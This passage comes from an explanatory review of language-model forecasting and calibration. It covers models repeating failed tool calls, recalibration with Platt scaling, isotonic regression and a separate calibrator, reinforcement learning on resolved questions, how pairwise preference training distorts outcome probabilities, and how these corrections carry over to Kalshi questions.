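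It is less clear that the models learned from their errors. The error messages contain the right answers, and none of the three comparison methods received them. A patient's true diagnosis helps predict the next one, because people with a chronic illness often return to hospital for the same reason. A model could use the earlier diagnosis without learning anything about its own mistakes. Giving the comparison methods the same messages would help separate the two explanations.

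Lu and colleagues also report that after a wrong diagnosis, the model got the next one right 54.8% of the time. Overall accuracy ranged from 34% to 64% across the ten models, so this figure could reflect ordinary accuracy rather than recovery from error. The study measured right answers and price errors, not probabilities, so it provides no evidence about calibration.

### When a record of failure invites copying

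Showing a model its mistakes can make it more likely to repeat them. *Feedback That Backfires* tested six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and compared the probabilities they gave to four possible software calls before and after they saw one of the calls fail. The failed call's average share of the probability rose from 6% to 54%.

To measure how much of this came from copying, the study also showed models the same call followed by a neutral acknowledgement that did not mention success or failure. This splits the change in the log probability of repeating the call into two parts:

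$$\underbrace{\ln p_{\text{failed}} - \ln p_{\text{before}}}_{\text{total change}} = \underbrace{\ln p_{\text{neutral}} - \ln p_{\text{before}}}_{\text{having the text to copy}} + \underbrace{\ln p_{\text{failed}} - \ln p_{\text{neutral}}}_{\text{learning that it failed}}$$

For the largest model, the total effect was 13.9, of which 11.7 came from having the text to copy. Learning that the call had failed should have reduced the total sharply, but it added the other 2.2, perhaps because the error message repeated parts of the call. Across models and tasks, the presence of the text accounted for 83% of the effect.

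Neither clearer error messages nor an instruction not to repeat failed calls changed the probability of a repeat much. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. In a further test, one of the models chose its own calls over 24 tasks, and 31% of its failed calls were exact repeats of earlier failures. Deleting failed calls from the record raised this to 80%, because the model always wrote its most probable text and so made the same call when given the same prompt again.

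Nobody appears to have measured this effect for forecasts, which differ from software calls. Repeating a failed call is nearly always a mistake, but repeating a 70% forecast after one miss is usually right. A probability is also much shorter than a call, so the model has less text to copy. Giving the model a table of results by probability range, instead of a long list of old forecasts, might help prevent copying.

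The result for deleted calls probably matters more for forecasters. A model that starts each forecast in a new conversation, with no record of its earlier ones, will tend to repeat the same error because nothing prompts it to correct a persistent bias.

There is little reason to expect such strong copying in the leading models. Within each model family, the larger model showed a weaker effect. A line fitted to all six models reaches zero effect at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model can move that point to anywhere from 20 to 79 billion, and the paper argues against relying on it. In the earlier experiment with swapped scores, GPT-6 Astra mostly followed the scores when they were moved, which is hard to explain by simple copying.

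### Correcting the numbers outside the model

A program can correct a model's forecasts without showing the model its errors. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) compared several such corrections on yes/no questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, excluding sports, weather and cryptocurrency. They fitted the corrections on questions that resolved before August 2025 and tested them on 1,614 that resolved between then and January 2026.

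Two of the methods fit a single curve that maps stated probabilities to corrected ones. One is a version of Platt scaling that works on the probability itself instead of its log-odds. The other, isotonic regression, fits a series of steps that can rise but never fall. Both apply the same correction to every 80% forecast, whatever the question.

The researchers' own method uses a separate small language model, with a billion parameters, to calibrate the forecasts. This model reads the question along with the forecast, so it can correct an 80% about a new law differently from an 80% about a product launch. They trained it with log loss on the outcomes and also to match the spread of human forecasts on each question. It produces a distribution of probabilities and uses the average as its forecast. The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4.

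| Forecast | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Claude stated it | 0.146 | 0.104 | 0.723 |
| Average of three forecasts | 0.143 | 0.100 | 0.736 |
| Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.034 | 0.723 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.129 | 0.038 | 0.724 |
| Separate calibrator | 0.125 | 0.027 | 0.742 |

The simple curves removed about two-thirds of the ECE and produced most of the improvement in the Brier score. As expected, they barely changed discrimination. The calibrator improved discrimination slightly because it could use the question as well as the forecast probability.

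Part of the gain may come from learning how often questions on these sites resolve "yes". When the calibrator saw the question without an initial forecast, its Brier score was 0.140, slightly better than Claude's uncorrected 0.146. But Claude was considerably better at telling likely events from unlikely ones; the calibrator's AUROC was only 0.650. Claude's forecasts were therefore informative but poorly calibrated, which recalibration can fix.

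The spread of the calibrator's distribution also helped identify forecasts likely to have large errors, since forecasts with a wider spread had larger errors on average. The models' reported confidence in their forecasts was a poor guide to their errors.

### Training on resolved questions

Retraining changes the model itself. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several forecasts for a question whose outcome is known, a program scores each one, and training makes the better-scoring forecasts more likely. If the scoring rule is proper, the model gets its best average score over many questions by stating the true probabilities.

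Log loss shows how this works. If a model's forecast is $p$ and the outcome is $y$ (1 or 0), the pull on the forecast's log-odds is

$$y - p$$

Suppose a model gives events of some kind a 70% chance. Each time one happens, training pulls the log-odds up with a strength of 0.3, and each time one doesn't, training pulls them down with a strength of 0.7. The pulls balance when the events happen 70% of the time, because 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.3 × 0.7. If they happen only 58% of the time, the downward pulls outweigh the upward ones and the forecast falls until it reaches 58%. Each outcome has only a small effect, and luck largely averages out over thousands of questions. A model that reads a list of results has to weigh them itself.

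Dai and colleagues tested two models that other researchers had trained in this way. OpenForecaster-8B started as Qwen3-8B and learned from Metaculus questions and about 52,000 questions that its developers generated from news articles. Its reward combined accuracy with the Brier score. Future-as-a-label-32B started as Qwen3-32B and learned from 5,120 yes/no questions about the news, with log loss as its reward. The table compares both models with the original models on the same 1,614 later questions.

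| Model | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.633 |
| OpenForecaster-8B | 0.157 | 0.084 | 0.663 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.661 |
| Future-as-a-label-32B | 0.137 | 0.046 | 0.677 |

Training roughly halved the ECE in both cases and also improved discrimination, so the models didn't just become more cautious. The training questions dated from before May 2025 and the test questions resolved from August onwards, so the models can't have memorized the outcomes.

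The trained models in *Do Your Own Research* and in the biology experiments described earlier also did better than untrained ones.

Retraining was not clearly better than a simple correction on these questions. With isotonic regression, the untrained Qwen3-8B had a Brier score of 0.141, better than OpenForecaster's 0.157, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.137, the same as its trained version. But the isotonic curves had an advantage. Dai and colleagues fitted them to questions from the same two sites as the test, while the trained models had learned mostly or entirely from other questions. Dai and colleagues also had an interest in their own calibrator doing well against both.

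Combining the methods can improve forecasts. Adding the calibrator to OpenForecaster improved its Brier score from 0.157 to 0.136. Future-as-a-label's score improved only from 0.137 to 0.132, probably because training had already corrected most of its calibration error.

### Preference training can spoil good probabilities

Developers often train models on comparisons, in which a judge picks the better of two answers. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, show that truthful comparisons can make accurate probabilities much worse. They trained a model to minimise

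$$-\ln\frac{p(\text{winner})}{p(\text{winner}) + p(\text{loser})}$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to each of the two outcomes in the comparison, and the winner is the one closer to what really happened.

A football example shows what goes wrong. Suppose two equal teams play a cup tie that must have a winner, so the true chances are 50% for each team and 0% for a draw. A judge who knows the result compares two of the three outcomes at a time and picks the one closer to the result. A draw is closer to an away win than a home win is, so the picks are as follows.

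| Comparison | Pick if the home team won | Pick if the away team won |
|---|---|---|
| Home win or draw | Home win | Draw |
| Draw or away win | Draw | Away win |
| Home win or away win | Home win | Away win |

The judge correctly picks the outcome closer to the result, but its choices don't measure how likely each outcome is. Each outcome wins half of its comparisons against each of the others, so the formula is at its minimum when all three have the same probability. The model therefore learns to give a probability of one-third to a draw, which can't happen.

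Shi and colleagues tested this with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, that forecast what would happen when a simulated robot arm pushed a cube. There were 12 possible outcomes, some of them hazardous. The researchers knew the true probabilities because they ran each push under all 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error. They first trained the model until its probabilities were accurate, then continued training in different ways.

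| Further training | Probability on outcomes that never occurred | Most likely outcome identified | Pushes wrongly rejected as too risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 95% | 1.7% |
| Pairwise comparisons | 39–43% | 94–95% | 13% |
| Same comparisons, allowing for how the judge picks | 0.5–0.6% | 91–94% | 1.5–1.7% |
| Actual outcomes | 0.4% | 95% | 2.0% |

More comparisons didn't reduce the misplaced probability. It was already 33% with 16 comparisons per case, and it settled near the 38% that the researchers had calculated before training. The same comparisons didn't cause this problem when the training formula accounted for how the judge picked winners, so the problem came from the formula, not the judge's answers.

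An accuracy test would not have revealed the problem, because the model still nearly always identified the most likely outcome. Choosing a new risk threshold removed most of the loss from wrongly rejected pushes, but choosing it required knowing the true probabilities. The model assigned some of the misplaced probability to physically impossible events, such as a cube both falling off the table and ending up on it. When Shi and colleagues removed these events, about 29 percentage points of misplaced probability remained, but the practical loss became small.

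The experiment doesn't show that preference training made commercial assistants overconfident. It used one small model and one task, and it applied comparisons directly to the probabilities of outcomes, whereas assistants mostly learn from comparisons of whole replies. The distortion also spread probability too widely, which is closer to underconfidence than to the overconfidence most studies find. The result does show that developers should recheck a model's calibration after preference training, even if its accuracy hasn't changed.

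### Do the gains carry over to a different market?

A correction is most useful if it also works on questions unlike the ones used to fit it. Dai and colleagues tested this on 3,208 Kalshi questions without refitting anything.

| Forecaster on Kalshi | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.258 | 0.116 |
| With isotonic regression | 0.258 | 0.152 |
| With the separate calibrator | 0.235 | 0.061 |
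| OpenForecaster-8B | 0.244 | 0.093 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.238 | 0.097 |
| With isotonic regression | 0.244 | 0.141 |
| With the separate calibrator | 0.228 | 0.059 |
| Future-as-a-label-32B | 0.258 | 0.159 |

Both the fitted curves and Platt scaling made calibration worse on Kalshi. The most likely reason is that events happen more often on Kalshi than on Metaculus and Polymarket. After correction, Qwen3-8B was right on 82% of the Metaculus and Polymarket questions despite an AUROC of only 0.64, which would be very hard unless most of them had the same answer, presumably "no". A curve fitted to such questions lowers most probabilities, which makes calibration worse where "yes" is more common.

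Training on outcomes gave mixed results. OpenForecaster kept part of its advantage over the original model, but Future-as-a-label became clearly worse than the model it started from. Only the separate calibrator improved both the Brier score and the ECE of both models, perhaps because it could identify which kinds of events are rare. Its Brier scores were still only slightly better than 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%.

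A fitted curve is therefore the easiest improvement for someone with a good record of resolved forecasts on similar questions, though it needs refitting when the questions change. The calibrator or retraining may add some discrimination. Score reports have changed the confidence that models state on quizzes, but nobody has shown that they improve forecasts of future events. In Kacholia's test, the models' written lessons changed the wording of their prompts but did not measurably improve their forecasts.
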